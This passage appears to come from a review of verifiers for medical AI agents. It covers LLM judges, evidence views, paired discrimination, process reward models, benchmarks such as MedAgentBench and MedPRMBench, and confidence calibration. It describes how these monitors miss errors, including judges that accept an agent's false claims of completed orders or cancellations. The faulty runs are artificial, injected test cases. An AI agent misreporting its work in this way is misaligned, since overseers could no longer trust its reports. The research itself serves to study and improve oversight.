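The argument is short, and Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, uses it as the starting point for an experiment. Let τ be a faulty run and τ₀ the same run without the error, known as its clean parent. The verifier sees only a part of each run, its view, V(τ) or V(τ₀). Language models produce their output partly by chance, so let f(V) be the probability that the verifier flags a run with view V. If the error leaves the view unchanged, then V(τ) = V(τ₀), and therefore

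f(V(τ)) = f(V(τ₀))

The verifier flags the faulty run exactly as often as the correct one. This is true whatever the model's size, training or prompt. It also applies to numerical scores, because the scores for both runs come from the same distribution.

The verifier can still guess. If agents often skip the blood test on one kind of task, a verifier could mark down every run of that kind and do better than chance over a mixed set of tasks. But it would also mark down the runs that didn't skip the test.

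In Mohammadi's experiment, this kind of guessing looked like detection. A script handled requests correctly at a simulated customer-support desk, and a program then inserted one error into each of the 300 runs. Four of the six kinds of error, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, did not change the reply to the customer. A judge with 14 billion parameters, which read only the request and the reply, still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these errors, depending on the kind.

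The verifier flagged their clean parents just as often. Most of its flags were on replies that announced a refund, including 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on the same replies with newer serving software, the detection rates for these four kinds of error fell to between 20% and 26%.

To remove this illusion, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with its own parent. Over n pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the parent. Paired discrimination is

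Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

which equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of parents flagged. A judge that flags everything detects 100% of errors and has a Δ of 0. One that flags 76 of 100 faulty runs and 5 of their parents has a Δ of 0.71. Unlike AUROC, Δ is 0 rather than 0.5 when the judge does no better than chance, and it depends on where the judge draws the line between pass and fail. It's also purely a laboratory measure, since a hospital never has the error-free twin of a suspect run.

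### What medical judges catch at each level of evidence

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied this design to medicine. The runs come from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated electronic health record with 100 patients. An agent can read the record, for example by requesting a laboratory result, and order drugs, tests and referrals. Only three of the original tasks required a drug order, so Ghafouri added 15 on magnesium and potassium replacement.

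Two agents attempted every task twice. A run counted as a clean parent only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter checker. The checker was a program with fixed rules about patient identity, doses, required laboratory tests and whether reported values match the record. Scripted runs were used where the agents had no suitable successful run. Of the 193 clean parents, 56 were scripted, including 32 of the 34 that involved drug orders.

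From these parents Ghafouri made 416 copies with one error each:

| Error | What is wrong in the copy | Copies | Final answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Another patient's identifier in a request or order | 60 | 50% |
| Wrong dose | Potassium or magnesium dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% |
| Wrong unit | Same number with a different unit, such as mg instead of mEq | 60 | 100% |
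| Ignored result | An order despite a result that rules it out, or no order despite a result that calls for one | 60 | 100% |
| Skipped check | No laboratory request before the order that depends on it | 38 | 100% |
| Misreported value | A value that contradicts the record | 60 | 0% |
| False completion | No order, although the answer reports one | 60 | 72% |
| Wrong code | A valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% |

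About three-quarters of the errors left the final answer unchanged. Another 60 copies contained only harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't reacting to just any change.

Six downloadable judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, then assessed all 669 runs. Ghafouri varied how much of each run they saw and also how the prompt told them to judge it. These are the averages when the prompt told them to examine each step:

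| What the judges saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's requests and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first row confirms the proof for unchanged answers. When the prompt asked for an overall assessment instead, Δ did not change, and the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs. A hospital that relied on such a judge would send more than half of the agent's correct runs to a clinician and learn nothing about which runs were wrong.

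Judges who saw only the answer also did no better than chance when the error had changed the answer, a case the proof doesn't cover. For example, if the record gives a magnesium level of 1.2 and the answer gives 2.1, a judge who can't open the record can't detect the error, because both numbers are plausible.

Showing the judges the record's responses as well as the agent's requests and orders raised Δ over all errors by 0.39 and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. With the full trajectory, which includes the agent's reasoning, Δ was 0.75 overall, but the reasoning contributed nothing to this figure.

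Stronger judges might do better with the fuller views, but no judge could score above zero on the unchanged answers. The tasks were also short, and each faulty run contained a single inserted error in one simulated system. Real errors tend to cause further errors, which could make the original error easier to notice or, by lengthening the record, harder to find.

The prompt can matter as well as the evidence a judge is given. In two of the tests at Mohammadi's support desk, the 14-billion-parameter judge was given the same evidence, which included every step. On errors that left the reply unchanged, its Δ was 1.00 when the prompt told it to check each step, but 0.69 when the prompt told it to assess only the reply. The Δ of Ghafouri's judges changed less, by at most 0.10 between prompts with the same evidence.

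### A skipped laboratory check

A task might ask the agent to check a patient's magnesium level and order a replacement if it is low. In the correct run, the agent requests the latest result, gets a low value from the record, and orders the dose for that value. The final answer reports the order. To make the faulty copy, Ghafouri deletes the request for the result and keeps the order and the answer.

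A judge that is given only the answer gets the same text in both cases. A judge that is given the agent's requests and orders can detect that the agent ordered a drug without first making a laboratory request. If the judge is also given the record's responses, it can detect that no value in the run supports the dose.

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs of this kind because, for ordering tasks, it checks the order, which was correct. The checker caught all 38 because one of its rules requires the laboratory request. Judges given the full trajectory flagged 95% of them on average, but they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the clean parents, since their Δ for errors of this type was at most 0.74.

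The order in the faulty copy is correct only because Ghafouri took it from a run that had included the check. An agent that really skipped the check would have to guess the dose and would sometimes be wrong. Its correct guesses would still count as right decisions under a standard like that of Hager and colleagues, which is based only on the final answer.

Agents sometimes skip such checks in unaltered runs too. Among 587 such runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, Ghafouri's checker flagged nine. In each, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked at the result that justified this. These nine are only 1.5% of the runs, and the tasks were short and stated plainly what to check.

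### Misreported values

The judges had the most trouble with values that contradicted the record. Even when they saw the full trajectory, Δ was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes. A majority of the judges flagged 21 of the 60 copies.

These errors are hard to catch partly because, without the record's responses, a judge has nothing to compare the reported value with. Supplying the responses raised Δ for these errors by 0.64. The judge still has to make the comparison, though. The agent chose the right patient and made the right request, so the only sign of the error is that one number in the answer differs from one in the record's response.

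The agent's reasoning made these errors harder to catch, lowering Δ by 0.18. Ghafouri's data don't establish why. A plausible explanation is that the judge takes the reasoning as support for the wrong value instead of going back to the record. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes this happening with web-browsing agents. A judge built on GPT-4o repeated an agent's claim that it had applied a filter, then passed a run that had failed.

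Some judges found the contradiction and passed the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for calling such runs safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value disagreed with the record. More evidence wouldn't have changed those verdicts, because the judges lacked a standard that made a contradicted value a reason to fail the run.

Ghafouri graded each error by the harm it could do. A majority of the judges missed 18 errors that could cause at least temporary harm needing treatment. All 18 were misreported values. However, Ghafouri set these grades by rule, and no clinician reviewed them.

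Telling a judge to check each step may even distract it from the final answer. With the full trajectory, Ghafouri's judges had a Δ of 0.59 on errors that changed the answer when the prompt told them to examine each step, and 0.69 when it asked for an overall assessment. More than half of these errors were misreported values. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, one reply ended by claiming that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though no cancellation appeared in the run. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi used four invented sentences like this one. The judge caught one of them every time and the other three once in 42 runs.

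### More medical knowledge did not make a better judge

Ghafouri's judges included MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's general model Gemma 3 27B with additional medical training. Comparing the two models helps test whether verifiers fall short because they lack knowledge. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma scored 87.7% with extra computation at test time on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while Gemma 3 scored 74.9%.

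MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3 as a judge, with a Δ of 0.73 compared with 0.81 when both saw the full trajectory. It also failed to flag four of the nine runs in which the agent ordered ten times the correct dose, while no other judge missed any. Nine overdoses are too few to estimate a rate, and one pair of models can't settle the general question. But if a shortage of medical facts were the main obstacle, MedGemma should have done better than Gemma 3.

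The training data may explain this. The 27-billion-parameter model was trained on medical exam questions, consumer health questions and about 200,000 synthetic questions. Answering them requires medical facts, whereas judging an agent's run requires comparing requests, responses and orders line by line. Training a model further on one skill can weaken another, but Ghafouri didn't test whether that happened here.

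### Adding a rule-based checker

The checker that Ghafouri used to select correct runs is also a verifier, and it has different weaknesses from the judges:

| Error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
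| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| False completion | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader has the highest total, but it needs reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. The checker and the judges don't need them. The checker missed every wrong code because none of its rules covered codes, while the judges caught them all. The checker was twice as good as the judges at catching misreported values, since a program compares two numbers the same way every time. Detection rose from the judges' 87% to 97% when Ghafouri counted an error as caught if either the checker or a majority of the judges flagged it.

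Adding more judges helped much less, because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together reached a Δ of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone.

The 97% is probably optimistic. Ghafouri had used the checker to choose the clean parents, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them, and adding it to the judges seemed to cause no extra false alarms. In ordinary use, some of its rules would flag acceptable work. The same person also wrote the rules and chose the errors, and a skipped laboratory check is almost by definition a breach of one of the rules. Still, the two methods fail on different cases, which is a good reason to combine them.

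*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate patient records, divides the work in a similar way. A program checks whatever it can look up in the log or the policy documents, and a GPT-5.5 judge decides questions such as whether the evidence supports a claim. The judge receives the patient evidence, policy passage or log it needs for each decision. Writing such rules for a whole field is much harder than for ten kinds of task, and turning clinical guidelines into executable rules is a separate research topic.

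### Omissions in clinical notes

A verifier can have all the evidence and still miss an omission. Hospitals increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when such a note leaves something out. The judges had both the transcript and the note, which gave them the evidence to detect the error, so the proof doesn't apply.

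Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed in one fact, which they removed in 293 pairs and added or altered in 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 on this scale, so the figures aren't comparable with Δ. Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

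Judges probably miss omissions more often because a missing allergy, unlike an invented one, leaves no sentence to check against the transcript. Rewording the prompt, taking eight votes and using software to search for better prompts all failed to make omissions reliably detectable. More reasoning helped some judges detect omissions, but it also helped them detect added and altered facts, so the gap remained.

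Changing the task worked better. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note, and a judge then checks whether the note contains each one. On a subset of the notes, giving a judge this list but still asking for one overall score raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The rule that turns those verdicts into a decision about the whole note also matters. The list has about 38 facts, so one missing allergy barely changes the share that the note covers. On the same subset, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete ones. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate.

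On the full set, this rule caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single long prompt that had the judge both list and check the facts caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both methods are improvements, but they still miss most omissions, and they almost never detected a fact missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it elsewhere. Their false-alarm rates were also much higher on real notes from commercial scribes (22% and 44%), so they would need new thresholds for those notes.

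Judges often miss omissions in notes, but Ghafouri's judges flagged 95% of skipped laboratory checks, a much better result even allowing for their false alarms. This is likely because a magnesium task names the test that the agent has to look up, so the judge can look for that step. A consultation contains dozens of facts, and any of them could be missing. Besides supplying medical knowledge, protocols might therefore help verifiers find omissions. If a guideline requires a physical examination and certain blood tests before a diagnosis, a verifier can check whether any of them is missing.

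### Letting the verifier look for itself

A verifier can gather evidence beyond what it is first given. You et al. review judges that are agents and can search documents, query a database or rerun a step before reaching a verdict. In the magnesium example, such a judge could request the laboratory result and check whether the dose fits. It would still need the agent's log to learn whether the agent had looked at the result.

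Evidence that these judges are more reliable is mixed so far. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. However, those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks whichever of two answers people prefer, not whether it can find missing evidence.

A judge also cannot look up the result of a test that nobody did. If a patient with abdominal pain never had a scan, the record may fit both appendicitis and diverticulitis, and a judge with access to the whole record could not tell them apart any better than the agent could. The most useful thing a verifier can do then is request the scan.

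## Verifiers trained on medical reasoning

Developers can train a verifier on examples of sound and faulty medical reasoning instead of prompting a general model to judge. Researchers call such a verifier a reward model because its scores can also serve as the reward for training another model. Most of the examples come from medical examinations, whose answer keys make them easy to label.

### Outcome and process reward models

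An outcome reward model gives one score, r, to a whole reasoning trace (the written steps that lead to an answer). Each training trace needs one label, y, which is 1 if the trace is correct and 0 if it isn't. In practice "correct" usually means only that the final answer matches the key. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss:

L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a correct trace, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

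A process reward model scores every step. Its loss adds up the same expression over all the steps, so it needs a label yᵢ for each one:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

An example from *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) shows why the extra labels are useful. An examination question describes a woman with double vision and an overactive thyroid. The first two steps of a model's reasoning correctly connect her eye signs with thyroid disease. The fifth gives the cause as an overactive sympathetic nervous system, when the real cause is an autoimmune reaction in the eye socket, so the answer is wrong. An outcome label marks the whole trace as wrong. Medical experts marked the first two steps as right and the last two as wrong, which gives a verifier much more information about the mistake.

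### Why step labels are expensive

Yun and colleagues obtained expert labels for only 180 steps, from 30 traces. Two senior medical students labelled every step independently, and a physician then reviewed all the labels. For training, the team sampled 16 traces for each of 11,678 questions. Even if filtering had removed half of those traces and the rest had six steps each, there would have been about 560,000 steps to label. At a minute per step, that would take one person more than four years of full-time work, not counting the time to review the labels.

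A common way to avoid this cost is to have a model continue the reasoning from each step N times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The soft label for a step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does.

On difficult questions, this method undervalues good steps because a model may fail to finish the argument even from a perfect start. In the thyroid example, it gave low scores to the two opening steps that the experts had approved. The hard label can also overrate steps on multiple-choice questions. Eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time, so a useless step could easily get a label of 1.

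A language model can label the steps instead, but *GroundedPRM*, a paper on process reward models, warns that such labels can contain invented facts. Where a field has explicit rules, a program can do the checking. In risk-of-bias assessment, for example, reviewers of medical evidence follow set criteria to decide how far a study's methods may have distorted its results. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) used rule-based checks for these assessments, but few diagnoses have rules as complete as these criteria.

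### Med-PRM: labels from retrieved documents

Yun and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label each step 0 or 1. Its prompt contained the question, the correct answer, the trace and a set of medical documents. The labels cost about $20.

The documents came from clinical guidelines, textbooks, a reference work for clinicians and a collection on rare diseases. A search program used the question and the reasoning together as its query, took 100 documents from each collection and kept the best 32. The prompt included as many of these as fitted into 3,072 tokens.

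On the 180 expert-labelled steps, the resulting labels had a correlation with the experts' labels of 0.74 on easier questions and 0.71 on harder ones. Between easier and harder questions, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34 for soft labels from sampled continuations, and from 0.70 to 0.31 for hard labels. The test was small, covering thirty traces from six questions. The labelling model had also seen the correct answer, which the trained verifier never sees, so these correlations measure the quality of the training data, not of the verifier.

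The verifier is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It reads the documents, the question and the trace, which has a marker after each step. At each marker, the verifier must produce a plus or a minus. The step's score comes from the probabilities of those two tokens, just as P(True) uses those of YES and NO.

Med-PRM scores a trace by its lowest-scoring step. In one example, the first four steps of a trace about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid are sound. The fifth step gives a blockage of the fetal urethra as a possible cause. One of the retrieved documents states that this blockage leads to too little fluid, and Med-PRM's scores fall sharply from that step on.

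Taking the minimum step score makes sense for ranking traces, since one bad step can ruin an argument. But neither the minimum nor the product of the step scores is the probability that the whole trace is right.

Med-PRM's headline results combine the verifier with repeated sampling. Meerkat-8B, a small medical model, averaged 66.7% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. When it answered each question 64 times and Med-PRM's scores weighted the votes, accuracy rose to 80.4%. A majority vote without the verifier reached 76.0%, so Med-PRM contributed about 4 of the 14 points gained.

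Retrieving documents also improved the verifier's average performance across the benchmarks, though even without them it beat verifiers trained on sampled continuations. The improvement gives some support to the idea that verifiers lack knowledge. One weakness is that the search happens only once, before the verifier has read anything. When the verifier is used, the query also contains a randomly chosen trace, so wrong reasoning can lead the search to documents about the wrong disease.

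### Med-TIV: searching while judging

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, let the verifier decide what to look up. Their system, Med-TIV, first writes an analysis of the trace. If it needs a fact, it writes a search query, and a search engine returns the three best matches from about 24 million passages of research abstracts and textbooks. Med-TIV then analyses the trace again with the new text. It can search any number of times before it answers 1 (no errors) or 0 (at least one error).

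In one example, a man with bladder cancer loses some of his hearing after chemotherapy. The trace attributes this to a class of drugs called taxanes. Med-TIV notes that doctors usually treat this cancer with cisplatin, searches for cisplatin's side effects, finds hearing loss among them and rejects the trace. It had named the right drug before it searched, so the search confirmed an existing hypothesis. A model that couldn't recall cisplatin might not have searched for the right drug.

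Training uses only whole-trace labels, taken from Med-PRM's public data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues report human labels for only 180 steps, so most probably come from comparing answers with the key. The reward for one attempt at judging a trace is a product:

R = R_c × R_f

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format, 0.25 if it is correct but repeats the answer markers too often, and 0 otherwise. The verifier judges each trace several times, and training strengthens attempts whose reward is above the group's average. If three of five attempts are right, the average is 0.6, so the right ones get an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong ones −0.6. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the trace provides no training signal, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues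 discard it and draw a new one.

In the main test, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered each question up to 32 times. Med-TIV discarded the traces it judged faulty, and a vote among the remaining traces' answers decided the final answer. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 61.0% to 75.3%, a relative gain of 23.5%. On the harder MedXpertQA, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 16.0%, a relative gain of 32.0%, but the model still got about five in six questions wrong.

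How much the verifier added depended on which model was answering:

| Model answering MedQA | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote after Med-TIV's filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed, 7 billion parameters | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

Med-TIV raised the weakest model's voting score by 9 points and the strongest model's by less than 1. All three models ended near 76%, which suggests that the 8-billion-parameter verifier's ability had become the limit. This makes the verifier less useful to a hospital, which would want to check the best agent it can get.

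A separate test isolated the effect of searching. Reinforcement learning without search raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. AlphaMed's score rose from 71.0% to 76.1% without search and to 77.1% with it. Search added about one percentage point for each model, or 12 to 13 more correct answers on MedQA's 1,273 questions. The scores don't match those in the main test, so the settings probably differed.

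Search would probably have mattered more if missing facts were the main problem, but its limited effect could have other explanations. Training on thousands of medical traces may have taught the verifier many of the facts it needed, and licensing questions cover well-established medicine that appears often in language models' training data. The passages also came from abstracts and textbooks, so the test didn't measure what a good clinical guideline would have added.

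Med-TIV also needed fewer traces than Med-PRM, reaching 72.1% on MedQA with four per question, while Med-PRM reached 70.0% with 32. This comparison counts only the computation used to produce the traces, but Med-TIV also writes an analysis and runs searches for each one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave Med-PRM their own collection of documents in place of the one it was trained with.

### MedPRMBench: which errors verifiers catch

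Accuracy on exam questions measures a verifier only indirectly. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether verifiers can find the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. They took 6,500 questions, each with a sound chain of reasoning, from seven medical collections and had language models insert errors of 14 types into a copy of each chain. The chains contain 113,910 labelled steps in total.

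Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material, including an additional set of training questions. Two physicians independently labelled each of 1,000 sampled chains and agreed on 84.7% of the steps (κ = 0.69). The labels are therefore still somewhat uncertain, even after this much expert work.

The main measure, PRMScore, rests on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty steps that the verifier flags):

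F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PRMScore averages this F1 with the corresponding one for correct steps. Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 general and medical models to act as judges, and trained a verifier of their own from Qwen3-8B on 6,870 further questions with the same kinds of error. These are some of the results on the chains with errors:

| Verifier | PRMScore | Faulty steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
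|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, the best prompted judge | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Med-PRM, as released | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on this kind of data | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |

The trained verifier found slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.4 but scored higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged about one in twenty correct steps, compared with one in four for GPT-5.4. It raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of the chains without errors.

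Med-PRM's low score also comes from false alarms, which may partly reflect a difference in labelling. Yun and colleagues told their experts to fail any later step that relied on an error, and in their examples Med-PRM's scores stay low after the first mistake. In MedPRMBench, a flawed chain has on average 9.6 steps, 3.3 of them faulty, and the first error comes at about the third step. About two of the steps labelled sound therefore come before the first error and four come after it. A verifier that rejected everything after an error would wrongly flag about two-thirds of the sound steps, and Med-PRM flagged 60%. The difference in labelling can't fully explain the low score, because Med-PRM caught the first error in only 66% of the chains.

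The trained verifier's success varied greatly with the type of error:

| Inserted error | Faulty steps flagged |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Misleading detail added | 95.5% |
| Invented finding | 86.4% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 84.9% |
| Safety check left out | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Prerequisite step left out | 53.4% |

Two of the three weakest types are omissions, which Fox and colleagues' judges also tended to miss in clinical notes. The third is false facts, for which a verifier most obviously needs medical knowledge, because the question may contain nothing that contradicts them.

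Training a verifier on examples of an error can help it detect that error. When Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, including chains with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20 points. For missing prerequisites, the gain was only 7 points. Physician review also helped. Without it, the share of faulty steps the trained verifier found fell from 77% to 70%, and false alarms on sound chains rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

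The 86.6 probably overstates how well the verifier would do on real mistakes, because the same process produced the errors in the training and test sets. Zheng and colleagues tested how well errors can be detected from a single step by training a simple program on only the words in that step, without the question or the rest of the chain. It reached an AUROC of 0.75 on a matched set of steps. This is partly because some inserted errors are clearly false even without context, but others may contain traces of how the models wrote them.

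### Finding errors and choosing answers

One might expect the verifier that finds errors best to be the best at picking answers as well. The two papers suggest otherwise. Both had the same three models answer MedQA 64 times per question and compared a plain majority vote with one that the verifier's scores weighted:

| Model answering MedQA | Gain over plain vote with Med-PRM | Gain over plain vote with MedPRMBench's verifier |
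|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 points | 1.0 point |
| UltraMedical-8B | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Meerkat-8B | 4.3 points | 0.2 points |

Med-PRM scored 30 points lower than Zheng and colleagues' verifier at finding errors, but it improved the answers more. When Zheng and colleagues' verifier picked the single best trace, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six tests. The two teams sampled their answers separately, which may explain some of the difference. Med-PRM had also trained on all 10,178 of MedQA's training questions, with labels that depended on the correct answer, so it may have learned to recognise likely answers as much as sound steps. Such a verifier could help a hospital choose between diagnoses but be unreliable at showing where the reasoning failed.

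### Transfer between mathematics and medicine

Most process reward models were developed for mathematics, where labels are easier to get. Zheng and colleagues tried six of them on medical reasoning, after checking whether each could reproduce its published mathematics results in their set-up. Of the three that could, the best flagged 31.7% of the clinical errors and the other two about 5%. All three accepted at least 94% of the correct steps. A hospital that used one of these models would see few alarms and might wrongly conclude that there were few errors.

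Transfer in the other direction, from medicine to mathematics, worked surprisingly well. With no training on mathematical labels, the verifier ranked fourth of ten process reward models on two mathematical benchmarks. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first error in a solution, its score rose from 10.8 before the medical training to 55.3 after it. On PRMBench, which covers several types of error, it found only a quarter of the faulty steps, but the model before medical training found about 8% when set to accept the same share of correct steps.

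A plausible explanation is that training on step labels teaches a verifier how to check reasoning in general, while its factual knowledge comes from the underlying model. Qwen3-8B is a general model that already had mathematical knowledge. The best mathematical verifier started from a model specialised in mathematics, so it may have lacked the medical knowledge it needed. The underlying model clearly matters, since a Llama version trained on the same medical data scored slightly higher on medicine, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

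### EviGen: artificial and natural errors

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which uses patient records to predict outcomes such as death within a year of leaving hospital. The system, EviGen, writes a rationale that quotes the patient's notes, and its verifier then flags doubtful steps for a clinician.

To train the verifier, the developers copied rationales that they treated as correct and had GPT-4o-mini introduce errors into three to seven steps in each copy. It invented claims, altered details, replaced specific statements with vague ones, changed the weight given to a finding, or attached a quotation to the wrong document. The developers also deleted steps from some copies to teach the verifier to notice gaps. The 1,800 patients yielded 167,400 training examples. After each step, the verifier outputs the probability that the step is correct and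 the probability of each type of error.

On artificial errors, the verifier separated good steps from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.978. But its raw probabilities were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.78. Platt scaling, a correction fitted on labelled cases, reduced the error to 0.03.

The verifier did much worse on rationales without planted errors. For each of 300 patients, Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten rationales, the verifier ranked them, and an LLM judge checked whether their reasoning followed from the quoted evidence. The top-ranked rationales passed 56.7% of the time, compared with an average of 53.0% across all ten ranks. Only the bottom-ranked rationales had a much lower pass rate, at 42.3%. The judge could be wrong too, so this is weak evidence about the verifier's true accuracy. But if the verifier had learned to spot natural errors as well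 as planted ones, the pass rate should have fallen much more steeply from the top rank to the bottom.

### From examination questions to agent trajectories

An exam question usually supplies every finding needed to answer it, so the errors in a reasoning trace are errors in reasoning or knowledge. An agent also has to decide what information to gather. It can open the wrong patient's record, stop before requesting a scan, or order a drug without looking up the blood test, and a verifier trained on exam answers was not trained on such steps. Even the missing prerequisites in MedPRMBench are milder than an agent's omissions. When a step is deleted from an argument, the patient's findings are still in the question, but if an agent never asks for a physical examination, the findings are missing too.

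Length is another obstacle. Med-PRM was trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, with 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) set aside for the question and the reasoning together. The notes, laboratory results and scan reports in one agent's run can easily exceed 750 words.

A verifier can directly compare sixty-four answers to an exam question because they all rest on the same evidence. Repeated attempts at examining a patient are harder to compare, because two agents may have ordered different tests, and the one with the better score may simply have ordered more.

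Yun and colleagues used AgentClinic, a benchmark in which an agent questions a simulated patient and orders tests. They removed the dialogue and presented each case as a single question, both to save computation and because runs that differ are hard to compare by voting. Med-PRM improved the answers, but the test no longer involved an agent's decisions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, came closer by scoring the choices a model makes while it searches. They worked with clinicians on 15 yes-or-no criteria for evidence-based medicine, such as whether a search seeks relevant evidence and whether the model assesses what it finds. An LLM judge scored each step on the criteria that applied to it, and the scores became part of the reward for training the searching model.

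With a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding only correct answers gave an average accuracy of 56.5% over seven medical benchmarks. Adding one score for the whole run raised this only to 56.8%, while using the same criteria to credit each step separately raised it to 61.2%. But the benchmarks used examination questions, and the model searched for medical literature, not patient information. In the tests of GLEAN, Med-PRM did poorly overall on agents that had to gather the patient's findings themselves.

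## Why confidence scores go wrong and how they are corrected

Most verifiers return a number between 0 and 1. This number may not be the probability that the decision is right, because nothing about how a language model produces it makes it match how often such decisions turn out right.

### Why a score is not a frequency

A language model is first trained to predict the next words in real text, so its probability for YES may be roughly right on familiar kinds of question. Later training towards answers that people prefer shifts that probability for reasons other than predicting text. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that this later training can make their stated confidence less reliable and too high.

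A written score is even further from a frequency, because the model generates "0.9" as text. The score may also represent something other than what the prompt requested. Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that a run was unsafe, and many that called a run safe wrote a high number, apparently meaning their confidence in that verdict. Ghafouri had to realign the numbers with the verdicts before measuring calibration.

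*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence. It then repeated the test with the right answer replaced by the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy | Written confidence | Chose "insufficient information" | Written confidence, right answer removed | Token probability, right answer removed |
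|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 19% | 0.69 | not available |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 38% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 0.90 | 37% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 0.91 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 0.99 | 24% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

In the normal setting, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while Mistral gave near-certain confidence scores throughout but was right half the time. Warning the models that clinical details might be missing lowered their average confidence by at most about 0.04. Written confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable. When the correct answer was removed from the options, Llama's written confidence averaged 0.97, but its token probabilities gave the chosen option 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of an even split among four options.

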